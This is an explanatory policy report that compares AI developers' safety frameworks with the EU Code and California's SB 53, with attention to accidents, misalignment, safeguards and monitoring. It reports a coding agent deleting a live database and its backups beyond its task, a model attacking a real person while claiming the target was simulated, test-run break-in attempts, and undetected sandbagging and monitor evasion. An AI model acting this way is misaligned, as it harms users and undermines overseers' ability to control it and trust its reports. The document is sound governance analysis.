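OpenAI and Anthropic repeat parts of their own policies in their compliance frameworks, but they don't necessarily run the tests twice. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic (2026) applies the same two chemical and biological thresholds under both its policy and its compliance framework, and reaches one conclusion on each threshold for both.

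| Task | Can one piece of work serve more than one document? | What remains separate |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous biological abilities | Yes; Anthropic uses the same thresholds in its policy and its compliance framework | The text describing the thresholds |
| Reporting on a new model | Yes; OpenAI uses one model report for the EU and California | Deciding at least every six months whether to update the EU report for its most capable models |
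| Writing a framework | Partly; OpenAI's public framework serves both laws | A fuller framework for the EU, and OpenAI's own policy |
| Reviewing the compliance framework | Yes; OpenAI plans a review at least once every 12 months for both laws | A plan to correct any failure to follow the Code |
| Assessing internal use | Partly; a company can reuse test results | Confidential summaries for California |

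Some of the separate work produces new information. For example, California can learn about a model from the confidential summaries before the model's full EU assessment is due. Other work adds less. For instance, OpenAI may label the same hacking ability High in one document and Tier 2 in the other, under nearly identical definitions. The company doesn't need to run another test, but an outsider has to work out that the two labels mean much the same thing.

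A company can reuse some of its work, since it can use system cards under SB 53 and earlier assessments under the Code. But complying with one is not enough to comply with the other, so the company still has to check one report against two sets of requirements. At OpenAI, different legal entities are responsible for compliance in the United States and the EU, and material changes to the compliance framework go to both a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation and the board of OpenAI Ireland.

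Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what this duplication costs. Meta has argued that differing state laws could create compliance problems and has called for federal law to override them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025). *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, also says a federal law could reduce the burden on companies. But it finds that the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice, which suggests the largest developers were already doing much of the required work.

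Different legal definitions would create more work for a company if each needed its own tests. So far the laws have partly converged, with New York adopting California's definition of catastrophic risk. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy calls on countries to harmonise their standards of evidence as well as their rules. Shared standards of evidence could save more work than shared category headings, because a company could then use the same test to satisfy several regulators.

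### Why keep two documents, and which one binds?

When it published its compliance framework, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. OpenAI says it is keeping both because the Preparedness Framework can use its own definition of catastrophic risk, change as the science develops and go beyond what the law requires. The Preparedness Framework also applies regardless of how much computing power was used to train a model, so it can cover a dangerous model that falls below the legal thresholds.

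Anthropic wants to keep its policy focused. Including every legal duty would make it longer and its priorities harder to see. A separate policy may also encourage more ambitious commitments, since a company might avoid promising difficult research or unusually strong security if it could be fined for failing.

The danger is that companies will put their most demanding promises in the document regulators can't enforce. TensorFeed, a technology news site, contrasts a voluntary policy that a company can revise whenever it wants with a compliance framework that it can't quietly abandon. OpenAI's documents give some grounds for concern. The Preparedness Framework names the kinds of safeguard each High threshold requires, but the compliance framework describes the tiers without assigning safeguards to them and says that OpenAI will tailor its measures "as appropriate".

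This could affect disputes like the one over whether OpenAI followed its own framework for GPT-5.3-Codex. That dispute began three months before OpenAI published the compliance framework. A similar complaint about a new model would now probably have to rely on the compliance framework's less specific promises. OpenAI still used the Preparedness Framework in August to judge Astra's cyber capability.

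In the first version of its voluntary policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company replaced that approach in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect. It published the change and its reasons, but SB 53's duty to justify changes would have applied to its compliance framework, not to the voluntary policy.

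Still, the binding documents are stronger in some respects. OpenAI's compliance framework has a much lower severity floor than the Preparedness Framework and covers manipulation. It also commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable unless the company adds sufficient safeguards, although OpenAI decides what is acceptable. Anthropic's compliance framework includes cyber offence, which its policy lacks.

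The voluntary policies may have some legal weight too. The law firm ZwillGen notes that SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks and how a company manages them. A company that publicly claimed to follow its voluntary policy while secretly ignoring it could break the law, but it could avoid this by changing the policy first.

Merging the documents would not show whether a company keeps its promises. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) criticises SB 53 for requiring companies to disclose their plans without verifying that they carry them out. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would go further by requiring companies to certify each year that they had complied with their safety framework and to let an independent evaluator examine their risk assessments. The evaluator could then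 notice a risk that the company had covered only in its voluntary policy, or had left out of both documents.

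## Where do plain accidents belong?

The Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI frameworks all cover malicious users and misaligned models, but none has a category for accidents. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves accidents out. Only the EU Code names them, in its definition of CBRN risk and in the list that guides its broad search for risks.

### Three accidents

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car-rental companies. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the agent ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. It guessed that this would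 affect only the staging copy. The command wiped the live data and the backups, which Railway kept on the same volume. PocketOS had a 30-hour outage and worked from a three-month-old backup until Railway recovered the data two days later.

That loss is far too small for any of the catastrophic-risk documents to cover, so a larger example tests their categories better. Suppose an agent made the same kind of guess about a hospital network's medication records, and 80 patients died.

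A wrong answer can also do harm when people rely on it. Shah and colleagues point out that medical staff often pass on key information by word of mouth, so a system that reads only digital records may miss it. A hospital's AI assistant could recommend a drug to a patient who is allergic to it because the patient had mentioned the allergy only to a nurse. The power-grid agent makes the same kind of error when it overloads a line because nobody recorded the overdue repair.

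One fault can appear in many places at once. Suppose hundreds of hospitals use software built on one model, and an update causes the model to misread a common dosage unit. They could all give wrong doses on the same morning.

| Accident | Developer frameworks | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent wipes a hospital network's records | No category, though monitoring for misalignment might catch it | Possible, through the broad search | Probably not covered |
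| A hospital or grid operator relies on a wrong answer | No category | Possible, but hard to show that the risk is specific to the most capable models | Not covered |
| One fault reaches hundreds of hospitals at once | No category | The best fit of the three, because the harm spreads through products built on the model | Not covered |

The EU Code gives a provider several reasons to look for such accidents. Samwald and colleagues list "lack of performance reliability" and use of a model for tasks that don't match its abilities among the sources of risk. The Code applies to models, not finished AI systems, but a provider should still consider the software that it can reasonably foresee others building its model into.

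Under SB 53, a mistaken deletion is neither an attack nor one of the listed crimes. Someone could argue that an agent that breaks an explicit rule has evaded its user's control, but that argument wouldn't apply to a wrong answer. The statute, as AGORA reproduces it, separately requires developers to report a "loss of control" that causes death or bodily injury, but doesn't define the term. A developer might therefore have to report the hospital deletion without having been required to assess its risk beforehand.

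### The argument for leaving accidents out

Shah and colleagues make the fullest case for setting aside accidents, which they call "mistakes". They argue that because nobody is trying to defeat the precautions against a mistake, ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, should prevent AI mistakes about as well as it prevents human ones. Where attackers are a concern, defences must already withstand deliberate harm, so they should also stop honest errors. They also set a very high bar for severe harm, and existing precautions have made human mistakes extremely unlikely to reach it.

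Their main remedy is to make AI more capable, since mistakes come from a lack of ability or information. They add three others for cases that need more assurance. Governments or companies can keep AI out of situations where a few wrong actions could be disastrous, such as deciding whether to use nuclear weapons. A "shield" can check each action before it takes effect, as one did for an AI system that cooled data centres. Companies can also introduce a system gradually, starting where mistakes would do little harm, as they have with self-driving cars.

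On this view, a developer should focus its limited attention on misuse and misalignment, and leave errors to the regulators and courts that already deal with unsafe medical devices and failing power lines. A catastrophic-risk framework that covered every error would also be very long.

Shah and colleagues make two exceptions. The first is that an AI system doing research might invent a dangerous technology without realising the danger. Their example is "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules, which scientists have already warned about. The second is military use, where competition could push governments to deploy AI despite extreme stakes. The EU Code's reference to CBRN accidents covers part of the research case. The military case largely falls outside both laws, because the AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes and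 SB 53 excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

### Why errors may not stay small

The argument depends on people taking the usual precautions, and at PocketOS they hadn't. According to heise's *AI agent deletes data*, the company's founder, Jeremy Crane, complained that Railway's system carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation. Crane blamed Railway more than Cursor. A confirmation step and a separately stored backup would have prevented most of the damage, which supports Shah and colleagues' view that ordinary engineering is the right remedy. But defences against outsiders didn't help, because the agent already had access through valid credentials.

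Making models more capable doesn't necessarily solve this problem either. A better model makes fewer mistakes on a given task, but its users may give it wider permissions, so each remaining mistake can do more damage.

Hospitals and grid operators can't inspect the models they rely on. They can test a system on their own cases and add safeguards around it, but they may not learn that it has failed in the same way elsewhere. The model's developer is more likely to find out. If the law leaves responsibility for accidents entirely to the organisations that use a model, it relies on people who know less about the model than its developer does.

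The most serious objection is that many systems can share the same fault. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each ask an AI system about the same rare drug interaction, and each system has a 1% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, about 10 hospitals get a wrong answer, and the chance that more than 50 do is negligible. If all 1,000 use one model that gives everyone the same answer, the average is still 10, but there is a 1% chance that all of them get a wrong answer.

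Asking a second agent may not catch an error if both agents are built on the same model. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls this problem "monoculture collapse": the agents can all fail on the same input, and their agreement then makes the wrong answer look reliable. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using mathematical models, in which backups and error detection reduce the risk from each agent's own faults but not the risk from a fault in the AI model they share. Its numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real market.

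Using models from different companies may help less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found across three datasets that more accurate models tend to make similar mistakes. In the simulated financial markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), two highly capable models from different companies had more closely correlated failures than two weak models from the same company. Misleading information caused tracking errors five to seven times as large as those from random noise alone, because the agents failed together.

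Software engineers encountered this problem long before language models. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, programmers working independently from one specification wrote programs that failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a recent replication by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, who had five coding agents, using 23 models, write 48 versions of the original program. They also found substantial shared failure.

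None of these studies recorded a real disaster, and results from a simulated market are weak evidence about what would happen in a hospital. But the studies weaken the claim that errors seldom reach catastrophic scale, because that claim is based on experience with human mistakes, which usually happen one at a time. They could also affect how the EU Code treats ordinary errors, which are hard to classify as systemic risks because weaker models make more of them. If shared errors become more common as models improve, a provider would find it harder to argue that the risk isn't specific to the most advanced models.

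### What else covers accidents in the EU

Two other sets of EU rules deal with accidents more directly. The AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure. Robustness includes coping with errors and faults, for example through backup or fail-safe plans. These duties fall mainly on the company that sells the finished system, which may not have developed the model inside it. The duties don't apply yet; according to the law firm Cooley, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, mainly because the technical standards weren't ready.

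The revised Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. It counts software and AI as products, and companies can't use a contract to exclude their liability for software defects, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

| EU rule | Example | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties for listed uses, including critical infrastructure | An agent that routes power | From 2 December 2027 |
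| High-risk duties for AI safety components in regulated products | An AI component in a medical device | From 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk duties for systems meant for public authorities | A system built for a government agency | From 2 August 2030 |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | A patient injured by faulty diagnostic software | To products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 |

The high-risk rules will have gaps even then. A company that lawfully sold a type of system before the relevant date can keep selling it without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A grid operator could therefore still buy an exempt system in 2028. Under the amendment, AI that only assists users or improves performance also no longer counts automatically as high-risk if its failure wouldn't endanger health or safety. For machinery, the amendment replaced most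 of the AI Act's high-risk duties with separate machinery rules. A general-purpose chatbot that a doctor consults may fall outside the medical-device rules altogether, because those rules apply to software that its maker intends for a medical purpose.

The Directive partly addresses users' inability to inspect a model. A court can presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult for the claimant to prove. It can also order a company to disclose evidence in an understandable form. But a manufacturer can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available when it released the product. That defence could matter a great deal if no known test would have revealed a model's error. Its availability will vary by country, since Finland excludes it and Germany keeps it, according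 to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. By August only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Twelve others had drafts, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

Neither set of rules would have helped PocketOS itself. Car-rental software isn't a high-risk use, and the Directive compensates individuals and excludes data used for professional purposes. More importantly, liability applies after harm occurs. It gives a company a financial reason to be careful, but doesn't require anyone to check in advance whether one fault could affect hundreds of hospitals at once.

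### What covers accidents in California

California relies mostly on general liability law. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that SB 53 dropped liability provisions and that industry lobbying had weakened the bill. An injured patient can sue for negligence, but must show that the hospital or the software company failed to take reasonable care. Strict product liability would remove that burden, as in the EU, but how far it applies to software or to a model's answers is unsettled.

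SB 53 was one of more than a dozen AI laws that California enacted in 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). Another law from that year, AB 316, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This helps the victim of an agent's mistake, who might otherwise find that nobody was legally responsible.

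Federal regulators cover some of the rest. The Food and Drug Administration oversees software that counts as a medical device, and operators of the main power grid must follow federal reliability standards. These rules apply to particular products or operators, and neither set requires a model's developer to look for a fault shared by hospitals, grids and banks. The gap for shared errors is therefore wider in California than in the EU, where a provider might at least find the risk during the broad search that the Code calls for.

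### Error or unwanted aim?

These rules depend on someone being able to recognise an accident, which can be difficult, as the PocketOS deletion shows. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, says that the agent "mistakenly deleted" the data after misinterpreting its task, but also refers to the agent's "autonomous decision" to delete the data.

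There is evidence for both descriptions. The agent guessed wrong about what the storage volume contained, which is an ordinary error and explains why the damage was so great. But the error doesn't explain why the agent deleted anything, because even if the guess had been right, it would have deleted a staging volume that nobody had asked it to touch.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had broken its rules, including one against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" that the user hadn't requested. Git is a program for tracking changes to code, and a call to a cloud provider isn't a git command, so the agent may have followed the wording of that rule but missed its purpose. Its confession is weak evidence of why it acted, because a model can write a plausible apology whatever the cause.

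Under Shah and colleagues' broad definition, the deletion would be misaligned if training had taught the agent to finish tasks even without permission. It would be a mistake if it happened because the agent didn't know certain facts about Railway's system, and both explanations could be true.

Harm alone doesn't show whether a system is misaligned because, as *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues, an aligned system can cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may cause none. If people call every unintended result misalignment, the term explains nothing. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) collects real incidents from public sources, and its classifier assumes an ordinary error when the evidence is unclear, since an agent that deletes files may have misunderstood or forgotten its instructions. That assumption will become less plausible as models get better at following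 instructions.

Better evidence would come from the agent's records and from running the same situation again.

| Evidence | Suggests an error | Suggests an unwanted aim |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning before the act | The agent holds a false belief and doesn't foresee the harm | The agent foresees the harm and goes ahead |
| Rerun with the missing fact supplied | It stops | It continues |
| Rerun with signs that nobody is watching | It behaves the same way | It breaks rules more often |
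| Behaviour afterwards | It reports what happened | It hides the evidence |
| Many similar runs | Its mistakes hinder its task as often as they help | Its mistakes mostly help it finish or score well |
| Internal activity | A probe finds no sign of the relevant fact | A probe finds that the model represented the fact |

No single row is conclusive. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) uses a model's written reasoning to distinguish deliberate harmful steps from mistakes, but that reasoning can contain a false excuse. In a July 2026 security incident at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked a real person while stating that the target was simulated. Someone who read only that statement might have thought the attack was a mistake.

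*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) tested that explanation by recreating the situation, editing the summaries that the model carried forward from earlier work, and asking it follow-up questions. Mythos 5 often attacked in cases where it said, when asked, that attacking would be harmful. A model that believed its target was simulated should have answered differently. The paper concludes that Mythos 5 probably engaged in a form of "motivated reasoning", justifying the attack with claims that the evidence didn't support. Every other model tested except Opus 5.5 also kept attacking, even though it said when asked that this would harm a real person.

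Better information would stop an agent that had made an honest mistake, but these results suggest that it wouldn't have been enough to stop Mythos 5. They don't show that the model had a lasting wish to hurt anyone, since it may instead have learned a habit of finding excuses to finish its task.

PocketOS could not easily have run such tests, which require the same version of the model and a full record of the session. Anthropic is much better placed to investigate. But developers' frameworks require them to assess misalignment but not accidents, so a developer that investigates its own model has less to do if it concludes that the cause was an error.

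## Which safeguards does each cause trigger, and which are shared?

A safeguard against criminals or misaligned models may also stop an accident, even though no developer framework has a category for accidents. Requiring the owner's approval before an agent deletes a database works whether the agent is following a criminal's orders, has misread its task or is trying to hide evidence. Other safeguards address only one cause. Checking customers' identities, for example, doesn't stop a model from misbehaving on its own.

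### Seven safeguards against three causes

The misuse and misalignment columns below draw mainly on OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, which gives examples of both kinds of safeguard. The accident column is an inference, and structural risk has no column because none of these measures addresses it.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its training taught it to refuse.

| Safeguard | Misuse | Accident | Misalignment |
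|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security | Main purpose: keeps thieves from running the model without its other safeguards | Little effect | Also a main purpose: makes it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere |
| Refusal training and jailbreak resistance | Main purpose | Little effect | Can help |
| User vetting | Main purpose | Little effect | No effect |
| Usage monitoring | Main purpose: finds harmful requests and suspicious patterns across many requests | Can help: may reveal a fault that affects many customers | Can help |
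| Alignment training | Depends on what the model learns | Can help: may teach a model to recognise when it is unsure | Main purpose |
| Monitoring of the model's own actions | Can help: may stop a harmful task that a user started | Can help: may stop a damaging step | Main purpose |
| Restricted permissions | Can help: limits what a criminal can do through an agent | Can help: limits the damage from a wrong guess | Main purpose |

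OpenAI notes that misuse safeguards, such as refusals, also limit a misaligned model's use of its own or another model's abilities. For example, if a misaligned laboratory agent requested help with a pathogen from a second model, the second model would refuse, just as it would refuse a terrorist.

Alignment training has a less certain effect on misuse. OpenAI distinguishes value alignment, in which a model avoids harm even without instructions, from instruction alignment, in which it reliably follows users' and developers' instructions. A model with good values should refuse to help a criminal, but one that only follows instructions might be more useful to the criminal, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warned, unless its developer's instructions rule out the harm. OpenAI includes that condition in its definition of instruction alignment.

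### What each threshold triggers

Anthropic calls its current protections against chemical and biological weapons ASL-3. They include classifiers, which are models that screen requests and answers and block dangerous ones.

| Threshold | Weight security | Other safeguards | Where the other safeguards apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High biological and chemical | Required | Against misuse | External deployment |
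| OpenAI: High cybersecurity | Required | Against misuse and misalignment | Misuse: external deployment. Misalignment: large-scale internal deployment |
| OpenAI: High self-improvement | Required | None | Not applicable |
| Google: misuse levels | Required | Against misuse | External deployment |
| Google: stealth and AI research levels | Required | Against misalignment and, for AI research, other routes to severe harm | External and high-risk internal deployment |
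| Anthropic: both weapons thresholds | Part of ASL-3 | Classifiers, access controls, jailbreak testing and threat intelligence | Mainly external deployment |
| Anthropic: misaligned systems | Not listed for this threshold | Published account of abilities, propensities, monitoring and overall risk | Mainly internal deployment for now |
| Anthropic: automated research | Research into defences against the strongest attackers | Logs of all critical AI development, alignment assessments and better jailbreak testing | Internal and external deployment |

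Google says its safeguards for misuse and for AI research differ because severe harm from each can arise in different deployments, while securing model weights generally helps with both. This distinction leaves out a malicious employee, who could misuse a model before any customer had access.

Google can also accept weaker security than it recommends if rival models with similar abilities are no better protected, or if it decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. That reasoning suits misuse better than misalignment, because a criminal who can already get the same help from a rival's model gains little from stealing Google's. But a rival's weak security doesn't reduce the danger if Google's own model copies itself out of the company.

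The timing of the tests may also cause a problem. Google commits to fully assessing a model's critical capabilities before the first external deployment, but high-risk internal deployment may begin earlier. Google says it manages risk throughout development "as appropriate", so it may well test earlier, but the framework sets no firm date. Google also doesn't require these deployment safeguards for further development. The Hugging Face break-in, which happened while OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test, suggests that models can do damage during development too.

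AI Lab Watch finds it unclear whether OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment for every model with High cyber capability, or only for one that can also work autonomously for long periods. OpenAI justifies the requirement by describing a model with both abilities, but the requirement itself mentions only large-scale internal deployment.

For its misalignment threshold, Anthropic mainly promises to publish details of its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the remaining risk. Its more ambitious recommendations for the industry include safeguards such as dividing up access inside a company, reviewing code and restricting what models can do. The standard behind those recommendations is a strong argument that a company's models won't carry out catastrophic sabotage. Anthropic expects to keep meeting that standard but does not guarantee that it will.

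The two laws largely let companies choose their safeguards. But the EU Code's security rules cover theft of the weights both by insiders and by the model itself, so a company has to consider a human thief and a misaligned model under the same rules, even if it has put them in separate risk categories.

### Why a misuse test can't replace a misalignment test

For every plausible known route to severe harm, OpenAI wants at least one good argument that its safeguards block it. It gives three possible arguments for misuse:

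- Users can't get the dangerous help out of the model.
- Monitors catch misusers before they do too much harm.
- Only trustworthy people have access.

It gives five for misalignment:

- The model can't carry out the harm autonomously.
- It consistently acts on human values, even in new situations.
- It reliably follows instructions that rule out severe harm.
- People and monitoring systems detect and stop harmful actions.
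- The surrounding system gives the model no means of doing the harm.

To test for misuse, a developer first measures what the model can do. OpenAI estimates what a skilled attacker could get from a model by testing a version that almost never refuses, using the best available tools. It treats the result as a lower bound because someone may later find a better way to bring out the same ability. The developer then tests how well the safeguards resist attack. It can measure, for example, how much effort expert testers need to get a harmful answer, or how quickly it fixes a known jailbreak.

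Some tests for misalignment work similarly. OpenAI suggests training a hostile agent, or having a person play one, to see whether a monitor catches it. Because the tester creates the hostile behavior, the result doesn't depend on how the real model tends to behave.

An argument that the model has good values needs evidence of propensity, which is harder to get because a misaligned model, unlike a person attacking a misuse safeguard, is itself the thing being tested and may manipulate the results. In its policy, Anthropic says that for the lower of its two weapons thresholds it cannot make guarantees against attackers who continually adapt. For misalignment, it says it cannot make guarantees about a technology that may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing".

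AI Lab Watch argues that good results from behavioural tests are weak evidence that a model is safe, because it could take catastrophic actions so rarely that none happened during testing. Suppose a model does something disastrous in one task out of 10,000. If it behaves the same way in tests as in real work, there is a 97% chance that 300 tests would find nothing, but it would do something disastrous about 100 times in a million real tasks. A model that could recognise tests might never do so during a test.

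More testing would help find rare misaligned actions that occur at random, but it would not help with a model that recognises tests. Misuse testers have an advantage because they can learn from each failed attack and try another, while testers looking for a rare misaligned action may not know which situation would bring it out.

A model's beliefs about whether it is being tested can also make bad behaviour hard to interpret. For example, Mythos 5 claimed that its target was simulated. According to Anthropic, the model wrote something similar while trying to upload a malicious package to a public software library, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet.

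Developers therefore support their evidence about propensity with evidence about capability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had no dangerous, coherent goals and wasn't good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence for this. The August 2026 edition relied on a similar claim, that Anthropic's models were unlikely to be able to secretly undermine oversight. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic acknowledged that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

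This support will weaken as models improve. According to Anthropic's policy, once AI does much of the research behind a company's risk assessments, the evidence may be suspect because AI systems could have manipulated it. Google's framework is vulnerable to the same problem, because Google can accept a misalignment risk at the framework's lower tier on evidence of propensity alone.

A developer can avoid some of this dependence by assuming the model is hostile. A monitor and a set of permissions that stop a deliberately hostile agent should also stop a real model of equal ability whose values nobody can confirm.

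### GPT-6 Astra: one dangerous ability, two sets of tests

GPT-6 Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity, is an example of how the two kinds of evidence are used together. OpenAI released it on 3 September 2026, two days after announcing the rating.

According to OpenAI, Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke through the protections of a hardened browser and, separately, gained full control of a hardened operating system.

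OpenAI then identified two pathways to severe harm. Malicious people might use the model for attacks, or the model might take unauthorised, misaligned actions without a malicious user. The company had to guard against misaligned actions during internal development as well as after release. The same evidence of hacking ability applied to both pathways, because a model that can break into hardened systems is dangerous whoever starts the attack, but OpenAI needed different tests for each pathway to show that its safeguards worked.

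| Result | Pathway | GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals in a set of cyber jailbreak tests | Malicious user | 59% | 91.5% |
| Attempts to break into off-limits systems when a hacking task was very hard or impossible | Misaligned model | In 56% of tests | None |
| Alerts for more serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks | Misaligned model | Used as the comparison | About half as many |
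| Usefulness of written reasoning to monitors | Misaligned model | Higher | Lower |

The share of jailbreak tests in which the model didn't refuse fell from 41% to 8.5%. Refusals still aren't enough by themselves, because a user can keep trying. With 20 independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 83%. Real attempts aren't independent, but the example shows why a developer also needs to monitor accounts over time. OpenAI combined refusals with classifiers, stricter behaviour for high-risk accounts and limits on who could use Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

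The break-in test was based on the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI gave each model very hard or impossible hacking tasks in a simulated environment and left tempting targets in the surrounding infrastructure to see whether it would attack those instead. Safeguards did not block anything during the test, so the 56% figure for Sol describes its propensity in that setting, not its behaviour in normal use. Astra's result is much better, but it is also only evidence about propensity.

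OpenAI also tested what Astra did after an automated reviewer blocked one of its actions. The model could stop, look for a safer alternative, try a similar action, or exploit a weakness in the set-up to get around the reviewer. OpenAI counted the last two as failures, and reports that Astra never tried to get around the reviewer. This result matters for accidents as well as misalignment, because an agent that accepts a refusal will do less damage when it has made an honest mistake, as the agent at PocketOS may have done.

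### Monitoring Astra outside the company

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the release reports that the company added misalignment monitoring whenever Astra uses tools in external deployment, and that this monitoring takes significant computing power. The system is much like the one OpenAI uses internally, and extending it to customers goes beyond what the 2025 framework explicitly required for a High cyber model.

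The system examines Astra's written reasoning and actions, and automatically stops activity that seems unauthorised. OpenAI warns that the system will sometimes stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, users may be able to review a paused action and continue, but in software that connects to the model directly, the task stops.

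Misalignment monitoring is closely related to usage monitoring, but it looks for actions that go beyond what the user authorised, while usage monitoring looks for harmful requests, including ones the user clearly authorised. If Astra strays from a task, it makes sense to ask the user whether to continue, but asking gives no protection if the user is an extortionist. A developer could run both kinds of monitoring on the same records, though a good result on one would not establish that the other worked.

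The *Safety overview* also reports a decline in monitorability, which is how well people and automated monitors can detect misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning. Astra controls what it writes in its reasoning better than Sol does, and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected. It could also sometimes complete sabotage tasks without alerting OpenAI's internal monitors.

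These results come mostly from tests in which people told the model to misbehave, so they show Astra's capabilities rather than its tendencies. OpenAI found no evidence that the model hides messages in ordinary-looking reasoning. It also reports that Astra is generally less likely than Sol to break safety and security rules.

Still, the decline affects how reliable the other results are. Alerts in the coding simulation halved, which may be because Astra misbehaved less, because its reasoning gave the monitor less to detect, or both. The break-in test is less affected because it measured what the model tried to do. But a model that can underperform without detection could, in principle, also behave unusually well when it recognises a test. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to check alignment beyond reading a model's reasoning.

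Anthropic has reported a related problem in which some of its training accidentally let a model's written reasoning influence the reward. This can teach the model to write reasoning that looks good rather than reasoning that is informative. As thezvi reports from the August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic estimated that this influence occurred in 5.1% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The figures suggest that a developer can weaken this safeguard by mistake, though they don't explain what happened with Astra, which a different company trained.

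### How an access gap changed Anthropic's risk estimate

A safeguard can do well in tests but not be running where people need it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a case from the same Risk Report, which Anthropic published on 14 August.

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they exchanged around 133 million messages with the models. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic says many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less capable kind of attacker it worries about.

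The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking of dangerous material and the recording of classifier alerts, so nothing reached Anthropic's reviewers. The same group of people had also been weakly vetted, so three nominally separate protections against misuse were weak or missing at the same time, two of them because of one setting.

Anthropic later used another model to search the stored conversations, and the model marked 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate safety testing, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 of the testing conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

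Anthropic nevertheless raised its February estimate of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. It had rated the risk "very low but not negligible", and now says the risk at the time was low, which is one step higher. The February report did not cover the contractor platforms, and Anthropic says finding the gap makes it more likely that similar problems exist elsewhere.

The risk estimate changed because Anthropic had been wrong about who could use the model without the classifiers, not because of any new finding about the model's abilities or how well the classifiers resist jailbreaks. A jailbreak test can measure how strong a classifier is, but a company also has to check that the classifier is switched on for everyone it is supposed to cover.

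Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from very low to low in the same report, for a different reason. According to The Next Web, Anthropic cited recent incidents in cybersecurity tests and said its own arguments probably still supported a rating of very low. thezvi disagrees and considers even "low" somewhat generous. The two ratings now match, but the misalignment rating mostly reflects uncertainty about how models behave, while the other reflects a known failure to control access. Better vetting of contractors would therefore give a company little reason to lower its misalignment rating.

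Weight security has limits that affect both ratings. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that ASL-3 security protects against criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It isn't designed to stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers, and Anthropic says no frontier developer has security that can. If such an attacker stole the weights, user vetting and usage monitoring would no longer protect anyone.

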